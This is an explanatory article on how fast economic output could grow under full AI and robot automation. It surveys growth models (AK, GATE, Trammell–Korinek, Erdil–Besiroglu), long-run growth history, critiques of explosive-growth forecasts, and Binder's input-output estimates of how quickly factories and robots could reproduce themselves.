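# How fast could the economy grow if AI did most of the work, and what could slow it?

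## What would rapid growth mean, and why has growth been slow until now?

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. The US growth rate has been steady for about 150 years, through the introduction of electric power, cars, antibiotics and computers. Economists and AI researchers disagree sharply about whether AI would change this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that an economy in which machines did all the work could double its physical output roughly every year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate automation continuing along its historical path and find that average incomes in 2060 would be only 13 percent above the old trend.

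These results conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different economies. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, studies an economy whose machines can already do everything. (The AGI of the title is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, study an economy that automates tasks a few at a time and depends on people for the rest. Much of the dispute is about how long that period of partial automation lasts, and whether it ends. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

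### Growth rates and doubling times

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes gross domestic product (GDP) as the standard measure of the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. For example, the flour in a loaf of bread is counted only as part of the loaf's value. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and the growth rate is the percentage by which real GDP rises in a year. World output is the total for all countries.

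GDP adds up different things by their prices, which causes problems when prices change a lot. Binder expects machine-made goods to become so cheap in a fully automated economy that he doesn't try to convert his result into GDP. His doubling refers to quantities of goods such as steel, machinery and electricity, so it is not a forecast that measured GDP would rise 100 percent a year.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate eventually become large differences in output. Doubling time, the number of years output takes to double, makes this easier to see. It equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate, which treats growth as compounding at every instant instead of once a year. An annual rate g corresponds to a continuous rate of ln(1 + g). If output grows 80 percent in a year, the continuous rate is 0.59 per year, and output doubles in 0.69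 / 0.59, or about 1.2 years.

| Growth over twelve months | Continuous growth rate, per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10 percent | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30 percent | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 80 percent | 0.588 | 1.2 years | 357 |

The 30 percent row marks the usual threshold for "explosive growth". *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines the term as growth of world output above 30 percent a year. That is about ten times the recent rate. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Among large economies, China comes closest to a precedent. It averaged 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018 while adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

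*The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Matt Clancy and Besiroglu, defines explosive growth slightly differently, as at least ten times the past century's annual rate, sustained for a decade or more. Clancy, an economist and the more sceptical of the two, calculated that ten years of 20 percent growth would raise income per person as much as about 90 years at 2 percent, and 90 years was once long enough to go from covered wagons to rockets.

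### Why adding machines is not enough

Economists describe how an economy turns inputs into output with a production function. A common textbook form is

$$Y = A \, K^{\alpha} \, L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles), L is labour, and A is the level of technology, which covers everything that lets the same machines and workers produce more. Economists call growth in A total factor productivity growth. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. Workers receive around two thirds of GDP, so one third is a reasonable value for α.

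If the number of machines doubles but the workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2 to the power of one third, which is 1.26. Doubling output this way would take eight times the machines. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops around the world. At first people would get more done, but eventually there would be nobody to use each new laptop. Binder makes the same point about factories. Building more of them today would achieve little without workers to staff them, which is one reason Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing what has worn out.

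Wear eventually stops the process. Suppose an economy has capital worth two and a half years of output, invests 20 percent of its output each year and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year (the values in Jones and Tonetti's simulations). At first, investment exceeds wear and the stock of machines grows. But wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, while output rises more slowly. With labour and technology fixed, the formula above implies that the stock of machines would roughly double and output would rise by about 26 percent in total before growth stopped. If the economy saved more, output would still stop growing, but at a higher level.

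But if the workforce doubled along with the machines, a country could build and staff a second copy of every factory, and output would double. New ideas could raise output further, because any number of factories can use the same solar panel design at once, while an hour of a worker's time can go to only one. So if doubling the people and machines also produces more ideas, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns, and it makes accelerating growth possible.

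### How easily one input replaces another

The argument so far assumes that machines and workers can replace each other only to a moderate degree. The elasticity of substitution measures this. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two things a buyer uses when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

Suppose a household drinks both tea and coffee and doesn't much care which. If coffee becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to tea and the household cuts its ratio of coffee to tea by 20 percent, the elasticity is about 2. When the elasticity is above one, enough of one thing can make up for having none of the other. For someone who wants only cheese sandwiches, the elasticity between bread and cheese is close to zero. Free bread would hardly change how much cheese goes into each sandwich, so a fixed supply of cheese limits the number of sandwiches, however much bread there is. Whenever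 the elasticity is below one, both things are essential and the scarcer one sets the limit. The production function above has an elasticity of exactly one.

The effect on growth depends heavily on whether the elasticity of substitution is between capital and labour or between tasks. Davidson reports that in many standard growth models, growth becomes explosive once the elasticity between capital and labour rises above one, so that some quantity of machinery, perhaps very large, can completely replace any worker. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can fully replace a person at a task if it is productive enough. But they set the elasticity between tasks well below one, so excellent machine performance at some tasks cannot make up for slow progress at others. Someone can therefore accept that AI will replace people very effectively in most jobs and still expect modest growth.

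### The long history

For most of history, growth was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. In the data Davidson uses, world output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400, and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. At those rates, output doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took about 6,400 years, and the second, which includes the Industrial Revolution, took about 500. If the pattern simply continued, growth would reach 30 percent a year within decades. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, found that a simple curve fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE quite well, and that this curve reaches infinity by 2047.

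Davidson does not take the infinity literally, and growth has already fallen below curves of this kind, which typically imply that the world economy should by now be growing around 7 percent a year. In the leading economies, growth stopped accelerating. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth in income per person at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. That has made the average American about twenty times richer than in the 1870s, but the rate has hardly changed, and electrification, the combustion engine and the semiconductor did not permanently raise it. A Conversable Economist blog post, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), suggests that the country may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

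Davidson attributes the change to population. Before roughly 1880, extra output meant extra food, which supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Capital, labour and technology were all accumulable inputs, meaning more output led to more of each, and increasing returns then made growth speed up. In the late nineteenth century, birth rates in the industrialising countries began to fall even as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. More output now made people in these countries richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Since more output no longer led to more labour, capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating.

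On this account, the twentieth century lacked the workers needed for faster growth, and no invention of the period supplied them. Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the debate, adds that human biology would have limited growth anyway, since a population cannot grow by more than a few percent a year.

### What is contested in this account

Estimates of world output thousands of years ago are highly uncertain, and Davidson concedes that growth may not have accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500. If it did not, history shows one large jump around the Industrial Revolution rather than ten thousand years of smooth acceleration. Most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change of this kind. The researcher Ben Garfinkel favours a slow version of the jump, spread over several centuries, and doubts that new ideas were the main driver of growth before industry. Roodman's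 own work gives the jump some support, because growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than his smoothly accelerating model can easily explain. A single past jump would give much less reason than a long acceleration to expect growth to speed up again, though it would not rule that out.

The best independent evidence for the population explanation comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had no contact with one another for about 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technological advancement exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 120. Still, five cases are very few, and Davidson notes other possible reasons for the ranking, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals suitable for farming.

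A rival explanation for why acceleration stopped is that new ideas may have become much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson considered this but favored the population explanation. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the increasing difficulty of research if population had kept rising with output. This argument relies on models, though, and can't be tested by experiment. Davidson gives about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent period of steady growth in income per person, which seems fair for a good explanation with little data to support it.

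### Labour that investment can increase

If this account is right, AI could affect growth in a way that electricity did not. L in the production function can stand for human labour plus AI labour, meaning work that AI systems do, alone or through robots, in place of human workers. A firm that wants more AI labour can buy more chips and robots. AI labour then grows like any stock of machines, by the amount of output invested in it minus wear, so labour again rises with output and there are workers for each extra laptop or factory. The biological limit also disappears, because chip production does not depend on how fast people have children.

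Forecasts of very fast growth depend on this premise. Clancy doubts it mainly because machines have been replacing dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators for generations, and firms could always build more of those machines, yet growth stayed steady. He and Besiroglu agree that for growth to be different this time, automation would have to become much faster or complete.

For AI to do most of the work, three conditions must hold, and they are easy to confuse. AI must be able to do the work, it must do it at a lower cost than a person, and firms must use it.

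Even when a machine can do a job, firms will not use it until it is at least as cheap as a worker. Suppose a worker earns 30 dollars an hour and assembles five parts an hour, so labour costs 6 dollars a part. If a robot assembles two parts an hour and costs 20 dollars an hour to own and run, each part costs 10 dollars, and no firm will want the robot. If the robot's cost falls to 12 dollars an hour, its parts also cost 6 dollars each, and this is when firms in Jones and Tonetti's model switch. As they point out, the switch itself gains nothing, because both methods cost the same that day. The gain comes in later years, as the robot improves faster than the worker.

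New technologies can also take a long time to come into wide use. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, more than 20 years before the talk. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Binder expects AI to spread faster than that and thinks a slow rollout would delay rapid growth but not prevent it.

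Full automation means that machines can do every task in production at a cost no higher than a person's, whether or not they are doing those tasks yet. When an economy first reached this state, most of the robots, chips and power plants needed to do this work would not yet exist, and Binder himself estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time.

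## What do growth models predict if machines can do all the work?

Once machines can do every task, an economy can grow by building machines and nothing else. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show why in a review of the theory that they revised in September 2025. Their simplest case is

$$Y = AK + BL$$

K is again the stock of machines and L the number of workers. A is the yearly output of one unit of machinery working without human help, which is narrower than its meaning in the textbook formula. B is the yearly output of one worker. Because the formula adds the two terms, enough machines can replace all the workers, and each additional machine adds as much output as the one before.

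Suppose people invest a share s of all output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by sY − dK a year. When machines make nearly everything, Y is close to AK, and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

$$g = sA - d$$

Economists call this the AK model. Each added machine raises output by as much as the one before, so growth doesn't fade as it did when there was nobody to use the extra laptops.

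If a machine produces its own value in goods every year (A = 1), people invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy's long-run growth rate is 0.2 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.15, or 15 percent per year. At that rate, output doubles every 4.6 years. If people and machines each produced half of output at the start, then after ten years output would be five times as large and people would produce a tenth of it. After twenty years, output would be 23 times as large and people would produce 2 percent of it, although they would still produce the same amount as at the start.

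| Yearly output per unit of machinery (A) | Growth if people invest 20 percent | Growth if people invest 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03 per year (doubles in 23 years) | 0.15 per year (4.6 years) |
| 1 | 0.15 per year (4.6 years) | 0.45 per year (1.5 years) |
| 2 | 0.35 per year (2.0 years) | 0.95 per year (0.7 years) |

So full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth. The top row matches the economy in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where capital is worth two and a half years of output. If machines working alone only maintained that ratio, and people kept investing 20 percent of output, the economy would grow at an ordinary 3 percent a year. To reach 30 percent at that saving rate, A would have to be about 1.6, meaning a machine would produce output equal to its own value in under eight months. A has to be estimated from data on real factories and robots, because growth theory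 doesn't determine it.

### Why growth would keep speeding up

If A rises, so does the growth rate. If A starts at 1 and improves by 2 percent a year, it doubles in 35 years. With a saving rate of 20 percent, growth then rises from 15 to 35 percent a year over that period. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a population of robots that doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

They also predict that research will shift towards raising A, the productivity of machines. Until now, machines have been easier to add than workers, so the most profitable inventions have mostly made scarce labour go further. Once production no longer needs workers, improving machines becomes the better investment.

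People might respond to all this wealth by saving less. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. It could if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer. Who earns the income also matters, because owners of capital currently save a larger share of it than workers do. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) show that automation pays for itself only when the savings of those who own machines and AI labour cover the cost of maintaining and extending it. Before that point, automation still relies partly on workers' savings, which it may be eroding. They don't estimate how close any economy is to meeting this theoretical condition.

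Fast growth of this kind can begin before machines replace people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines build more machines unaided, while consumer goods still require people. If consumer goods follow the textbook formula with α at one third, consumption grows 5 percent a year when the stock of machines grows 15 percent a year. But if people are harder to replace than that formula implies, consumption grows only as fast as technology makes workers more productive, so living standards could rise much more slowly than the output of steel and robots.

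### When expensive robots become worth building

The first machines able to do everything a worker does might cost far more than the worker. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages can eventually make them profitable anyway. In this model, a share z of capital is ordinary equipment and the rest is robots:

$$Y = A\,(zK)^{\alpha}\,\big(L + \theta(1-z)K\big)^{1-\alpha}$$

A is again the general level of technology. One unit of capital in the form of robots does the work of θ workers, so a robot that replaces one worker costs 1/θ. At first it is best to build only equipment. As technology improves and equipment accumulates, the return on equipment stays about the same, but an hour of work becomes more valuable. Robots are worth building once

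$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With α at one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the US capital stock at 70 trillion dollars and the workforce at 165 million, or about 424,000 dollars per worker. By this formula, a robot that could do everything an average worker does would already be a good investment at any price below about 850,000 dollars, if it lasted as long as other capital and cost nothing to run. A 2-million-dollar robot would become worthwhile when capital per worker reached 1 million dollars, which would take about 43 years at 2 percent growth. The obstacle today is capability more than price, since nobody sells a robot that can do everything a worker does.

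After the threshold, output is again proportional to capital and the AK result applies. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if such machines can be built at some cost, a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, whether or not current data point to one. Their conclusion requires wages to keep rising until using the machines is profitable, and it does not predict when the growth would begin.

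Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models an economy in which computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage and later do most jobs. Wages rise early on because the machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but wages can eventually fall as fast as computer prices. Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth in Hanson's model rises from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

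### What a fixed amount of land does

A real economy also uses things that investment cannot multiply, such as land. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input W to the formula. When machines do all the work, it becomes

$$Y = A\,K^{a}\,W^{1-a}$$

where a is the share of income that goes to accumulable inputs. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, g. Output growth is then the growth of technology plus a times the growth of capital, or g = gA + a·g. Solving for g gives

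$$g = \frac{g_A}{1-a}$$

Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year. Today only capital can be accumulated, and it earns about a third of income, so the formula gives 1.5 percent growth. If automation made labour accumulable too and natural resources kept 5 percent of income, the accumulable share, a, would be 0.95 and growth would be 20 percent. Growth would be 10 percent if land and resources took 10 percent of income, and 50 percent if they took 2 percent. Trammell and Korinek put the actual resource share below 5 percent and see no clear rise in it.

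But the economy approaches 20 percent growth only in the long run, and very slowly when a is close to one. Consider an economy that has just become fully automated, with capital worth two and a half years of output. It saves 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Under the same equations, it grows at just under 4 percent a year at the start and only about 7 percent after fifty years. If each unit of machinery instead produced output worth twice its own value each year, growth would start above 30 percent and drift down towards 20. So for the first several decades, growth depends mainly on how quickly machines can produce more machines, and the long-run rate matters little.

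This version of land is also a mild constraint, because more machines can always make up for having less of it. If machines can't make up for a shortage of the fixed input, output eventually stops growing however many machines there are, and the input's owners collect nearly all income. After that, output can grow only as fast as people find ways to produce more with the same amount of the input.

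The low resource share does not show which case applies. Trammell and Korinek point out that energy is hard to replace over short periods and easier over long ones. Its share may have stayed low only because technology kept making the supply go further, and a machine economy doubling every few years would leave less time for such adjustments. Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to make a rough estimate of the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since early farming and has run into one major new bottleneck, slow population growth. From this they get a 40 percent chance of hitting another before growth rises tenfold again, which they then lower because they see plenty of room in land and energy. The 40 percent rests on a single past case, so it shows little more than that an unforeseen bottleneck is quite possible.

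### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

In a review written at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI could produce explosive growth through increasing returns, rapid growth in the number of AI workers, and a burst of output from rapid automation.

Increasing returns come from research. Using an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If doubling all the machines in production, including AI workers, multiplied output by only 1.60 because some inputs were fixed, the two effects together would exactly double output, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. If production scales any better than this, each doubling of inputs more than doubles output and growth accelerates. The threshold exponent on machines is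 therefore 0.68, well below the exponent of one in the AK model. This result assumes that automated research works about as well as the human research behind Bloom's estimate.

The number of AI workers could also grow fast enough without any new technology. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost c of an AI worker, in dollars, satisfies

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times 150{,}000$$

To estimate c, they took a best guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and priced that much computation at 2023 rates. This came to about 15,000 dollars per worker, so a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough. But the result is sensitive to the estimate for the brain. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, the cost rises to 150,000 dollars, and people would have to invest everything they produced. The model also leaves out robot bodies. An industrial welding robot cost around 100,000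 dollars in the source they cite, and adding one per worker would push the required saving rate above 80 percent. However, c could fall. They estimated that the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, and AI workers could become more efficient than brains. The argument is therefore stronger for office work than for physical work, and stronger the later such AI arrives.

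Even if some work always needs people, automating the rest quickly could cause a burst of growth. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, machines do 90 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities, all workers move to the other 10 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output rises a hundredfold. That is growth of 58 percent a year if the rise takes ten years, but an average of less than 30 percent if it takes more than about 18. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because the amount of work machines can do is far from unlimited. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million human-level AI workers.

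They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Elsewhere in the same review, they give roughly even odds of explosive growth if near-complete automation happens. These estimates are consistent only if they think such automation is very likely by 2100. The odds are their own judgement after weighing nine objections, not the output of a model. They warn against high confidence because the models have been tested only on economies that grew far more slowly and relied on human workers.

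### GATE: simulating the transition

The AK model describes an economy after full automation. *GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Besiroglu and other researchers at Epoch AI, presents a larger model that simulates the years before full automation.

GATE has three linked parts: computing, automation and production. In the first, investment buys more chips and pays for research into better chips and software. In the second, a larger stock of computation trains AI that can do more tasks and runs more copies of it. In the third, these AI workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, some of which goes back into computing. The model assumes a planner who can see the whole future and chooses how much to consume and invest each year to make a typical household as well off as possible. By default, there is no land or other fixed input, and technology outside AI never improves. As automation nears completion,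 the economy behaves more and more like the AK model.

Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent 3 percent during automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that with GATE's default settings, growth passes 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do about 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that the effects were so large so far from full automation.

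The default run also has world output growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also tried a more conservative version, which assumes that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors are unsure whether AI will ever get past 30 percent of tasks, and that workers never move out of the tasks AI takes over. With all three assumptions, growth was 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

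GATE does worst on current AI investment, the quantity that is easiest to check. In the model, the optimal investment in 2025 is 25 trillion dollars, about a quarter of world output. Adding the research and investor problems lowers this only to 15 percent of output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but concede that investors may see something the model leaves out. One possible omission is the need for robots. GATE assumes that software alone can replace people at every task, including physical ones, which makes early investment look far more rewarding than it is.

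Results also depend on how easily one task can substitute for another. Suppose AI labour became unlimited in a third of tasks and no workers moved. At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, the economy's effective labour would rise by 87 percent, but at the lowest value the model allows, about 0.17, it would rise by only 8 percent. The default comes from estimates of substitution between capital and labour, whereas Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks much lower. Potlogea and Ho found that tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, was more worried that it keeps the elasticity fixed. Golub noted that people and AI may work together very differently as AI improves, and that many of the model's qualitative predictions might then no longer hold.

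Epoch AI says in its guide to GATE that the simulations are not its own forecasts and that some odd results may come from errors in the solution method. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* still presents GATE as an illustration of how AI could cause explosive growth, with over a fifth of output reinvested in AI. GATE is useful for seeing how investment and automation reinforce each other, but its dates and percentages deserve little weight.

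### Do the models assume their conclusion?

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of the models' assumptions. It compares the case for such growth to an old joke in which an economist, stranded with tinned food, begins, "Assume a can-opener." If machines can replace workers and investment can multiply machines, explosive growth follows directly.

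Part of this criticism is that the AK model depends on what economists call a knife edge. It gives steady growth forever only if the exponent on capital is exactly one. At any lower value, growth eventually fades unless technology keeps improving, though this can take a long time. If the earlier economy, which grows at 0.15 per year, had an exponent of 0.95 and fixed technology, then by the time it had a hundred times as many machines, each one would produce 21 percent less and the stock would still be growing at 0.11 per year. With an exponent of 0.68, each machine would produce 77 percent less at that size, and growth would stop before the stock got that large. So growth can last a long time if the exponent is slightly below one, but not if it is far below, at least without the help from research that Erdil and Besiroglu describe.

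The think tank also doubts that people would buy so much, since someone who owns a hundred cars can still drive only one at a time. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that multiplying each person's consumption is harder than multiplying the number of people. But they point out that bringing everyone in a country up to the living standard of its richest residents would raise output enormously, with no new technology. Saturation might slow growth later, but it is a poor reason to expect little growth at the start, when most people in the world could still use a better house.

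The objection is strongest on whether machines can replace workers, because none of these models shows that machines will be able to do all the work. The AK model assumes this, and GATE assumes that enough computation will automate any task. Current data do not show it happening yet. Trammell and Korinek note that capital and labour still complement each other across the economy and that growth is not rising.

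The models show that growth will speed up a great deal if machines can do all the work, including making more machines, and can reproduce quickly, unless some other essential input runs short. This narrows the dispute, because someone who accepts full automation but expects growth to stay near 3 percent must believe that machines will take years to produce output equal to their own value, that people will reinvest very little, or that something other than labour will hold output back.

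## How fast can factories and robots reproduce themselves?

Official statistics on American industry contain most of the data needed to estimate how quickly machines could produce more machines of equal value. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, uses them to calculate the maximum self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call this the von Neumann rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

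### An economy with one good

Imagine an economy that makes only machines, which build more machines. Let k be the value of the machines it takes to produce one unit of output a year, and d the fraction of machines that wears out each year. If people reinvest everything, the AK formula, with A equal to 1/k, becomes

$$g = \frac{1}{k} - d$$

Suppose it takes $1.50 of machines to produce $1 of output a year, and 8 percent of machines wear out each year. Growth is then 1/1.50 − 0.08 = 0.59 per year, and the economy doubles in 1.2 years. If it took $3 of machines instead, growth would be 0.25 per year and the economy would double in 2.7 years.

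### From one good to 398

A steel mill needs ore, coal, electricity, cranes and buildings, and other industries use steel to make each of these. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what every industry buys from every other. The column for cars, for example, lists how many cents of steel, electricity and other inputs go into a dollar of cars. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the results to build the tables, most recently for 2017.

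These recipes cover only what an industry uses up. A car factory uses up steel, but its presses last for years. So Binder adds a table of capital, which gives the value of each kind of machine, vehicle and building that an industry holds per dollar of yearly output. Private equipment and structures are worth about 27 trillion dollars, and roads, water systems and public power plants add about 7 trillion. Another table gives the rate of wear, which is typically 10 to 20 percent of value a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures.

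An example with two industries shows how the tables fit together. Suppose a dollar of machines takes 40 cents of steel to make. Machine works need $1.20 of machines per dollar of yearly output, and steel mills need $2. To make a dollar of machines a year, the economy needs $1.20 of machines in the machine works and 80 cents of machines in the mills, or $2 in all. If 10 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy can grow at 1/2 − 0.10 = 0.40, or 40 percent, per year. But it must make exactly 40 cents of steel for each dollar of machines. If it has too many mills, steel piles up, and if it has too few, machine works stand idle.

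With 398 industries, the same condition is

$$x = Mx + Dx + g\,Cx$$

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, M gives the materials it uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and C the capital it needs. The left side is everything the economy makes, and the right side divides that output among materials, replacements and enough new capital for every industry to grow at rate g. Nothing goes to households or abroad. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that one mix of industries lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate. Binder solves for that mix and rate.

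### Why machinery and metals matter so much

Suppose a country has 100 factories, each of which could build one new factory a year if it had the right equipment. Only 20 have it, and the other 80 make consumer goods. If 5 factories wear out each year, the country gains 15, so it grows 15 percent. If all 100 could build factories, it would grow 95 percent with no better technology. The fastest-growing economy therefore makes mostly capital goods:

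| Industry | Share of US output today | Share at the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7 percent | 19.5 percent |
| Machinery | 1.1 percent | 17.1 percent |
| Primary metals | 0.6 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Electronics | 1.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8 percent | 6.2 percent |

These industries' share of output would rise from about a tenth today to more than 60 percent. These shares are only a rough guide because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers how an economy that makes too little machinery and metal could make this shift, which would take several years.

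### The results

Growth also depends on how many hours factories run. In a Census Bureau survey, manufacturers report how much they could produce in a national emergency, with staff around the clock but normal stops for maintenance. Binder finds that, if labour were free, the economy could grow at 0.61 per year with plants running as they do now, 0.85 with emergency operation, and 1.38 if every plant ran nonstop. Binder expects a robot economy's growth rate to fall between the last two figures. The table starts from free labour and adds one cost at a time.

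| What the calculation includes | Rate per year, emergency use | Doubling time | Growth over twelve months | Rate per year, today's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 134 percent | 0.61 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 120 percent | 0.56 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 101 percent | 0.51 |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 80 percent | 0.45 |
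| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 38 percent | 0.23 |

The last row matters most for the wider dispute. With emergency use of plants, physical output still grows faster than 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth. If plants keep today's operating hours, it grows 26 percent a year.

Dearer mining and energy means that mines, wells and fossil fuels need twice as much capital as now. Construction lags matter because the materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a one-good economy where output takes τ years to become working capital. Machines that start work today come from output made τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. Ignoring wear, this gives

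$$g = \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-g\tau}$$

If 1/k, the productivity of the machines, is 1, growth is 1.0 per year with no construction lag, 0.70 with a half-year lag and 0.43 with a two-year lag. Better machines help much less when construction is slow. With the two-year lag, doubling their productivity raises growth only from 0.43 to 0.60.

For the table, Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Materials go into a building gradually, so a six-month average lag corresponds to about a year of construction. This assumption is fairly cautious. Most factories take one to two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.46.

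The recipes, capital stocks, wear and spare capacity come from official surveys and accounts, but the price and ability of robots, the computing each AI worker needs, and the share of output reinvested are Binder's judgements. Full automation is also an assumption, though Binder notes that the result mainly requires it in manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analyses show that explosive growth is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, and Binder partly agrees, writing that a forecast of slow growth may be right if it assumes that full automation won't happen.

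To track whether industries are approaching that point, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses the share of each dollar spent on a good that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every supplier down the chain. If a group of industries could reproduce itself without people, almost none of that dollar would go to workers.

### What a robot costs and what it replaces

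If a robot does the work of a person who costs 30 dollars an hour, and runs all 8,760 hours of the year, its work is worth about 263,000 dollars a year. A robot that costs 30,000 dollars would then pay for itself in 30,000 / 263,000 = 0.11 years, or about six weeks.

The 30,000-dollar figure is a forecast. Binder puts the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but expects mass production to make them much cheaper because their parts resemble those of a car. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about 13,500 dollars, and Tesla reportedly aims for 20,000 dollars for its full-sized one.

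The calculation also assumes that the robot works as fast and as well as a person, never waits for work and costs nothing to repair. If it cost 100,000 dollars and did half as much useful work, it would take nine months to pay for itself. At 200,000 dollars and a quarter of the work, it would take three years, and the robot's lifespan would then matter a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a payback time of about six months at 100,000 dollars, and notes that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their own earnings would allow.

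The first robots could pay for themselves in six weeks, but the economy would take longer to double. These robots earn so much because they work in factories that already exist. Once those are full, more robots need more buildings, machine tools and power stations, which take up most of the investment. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of output and data centres are 0.5 percent, so paying for robots and data centres lowers growth only from 0.85 to 0.79 per year.

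If robots cost ten times as much and AI workers need ten times as much computing, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, a reduction of about 40 percent. The economy still grows extremely fast, doubling in 1.5 years, before accounting for more expensive mining, lags or consumption. A 40 percent reduction is hard to call insignificant, though Binder later wrote that a tenfold cost increase would not significantly affect growth.

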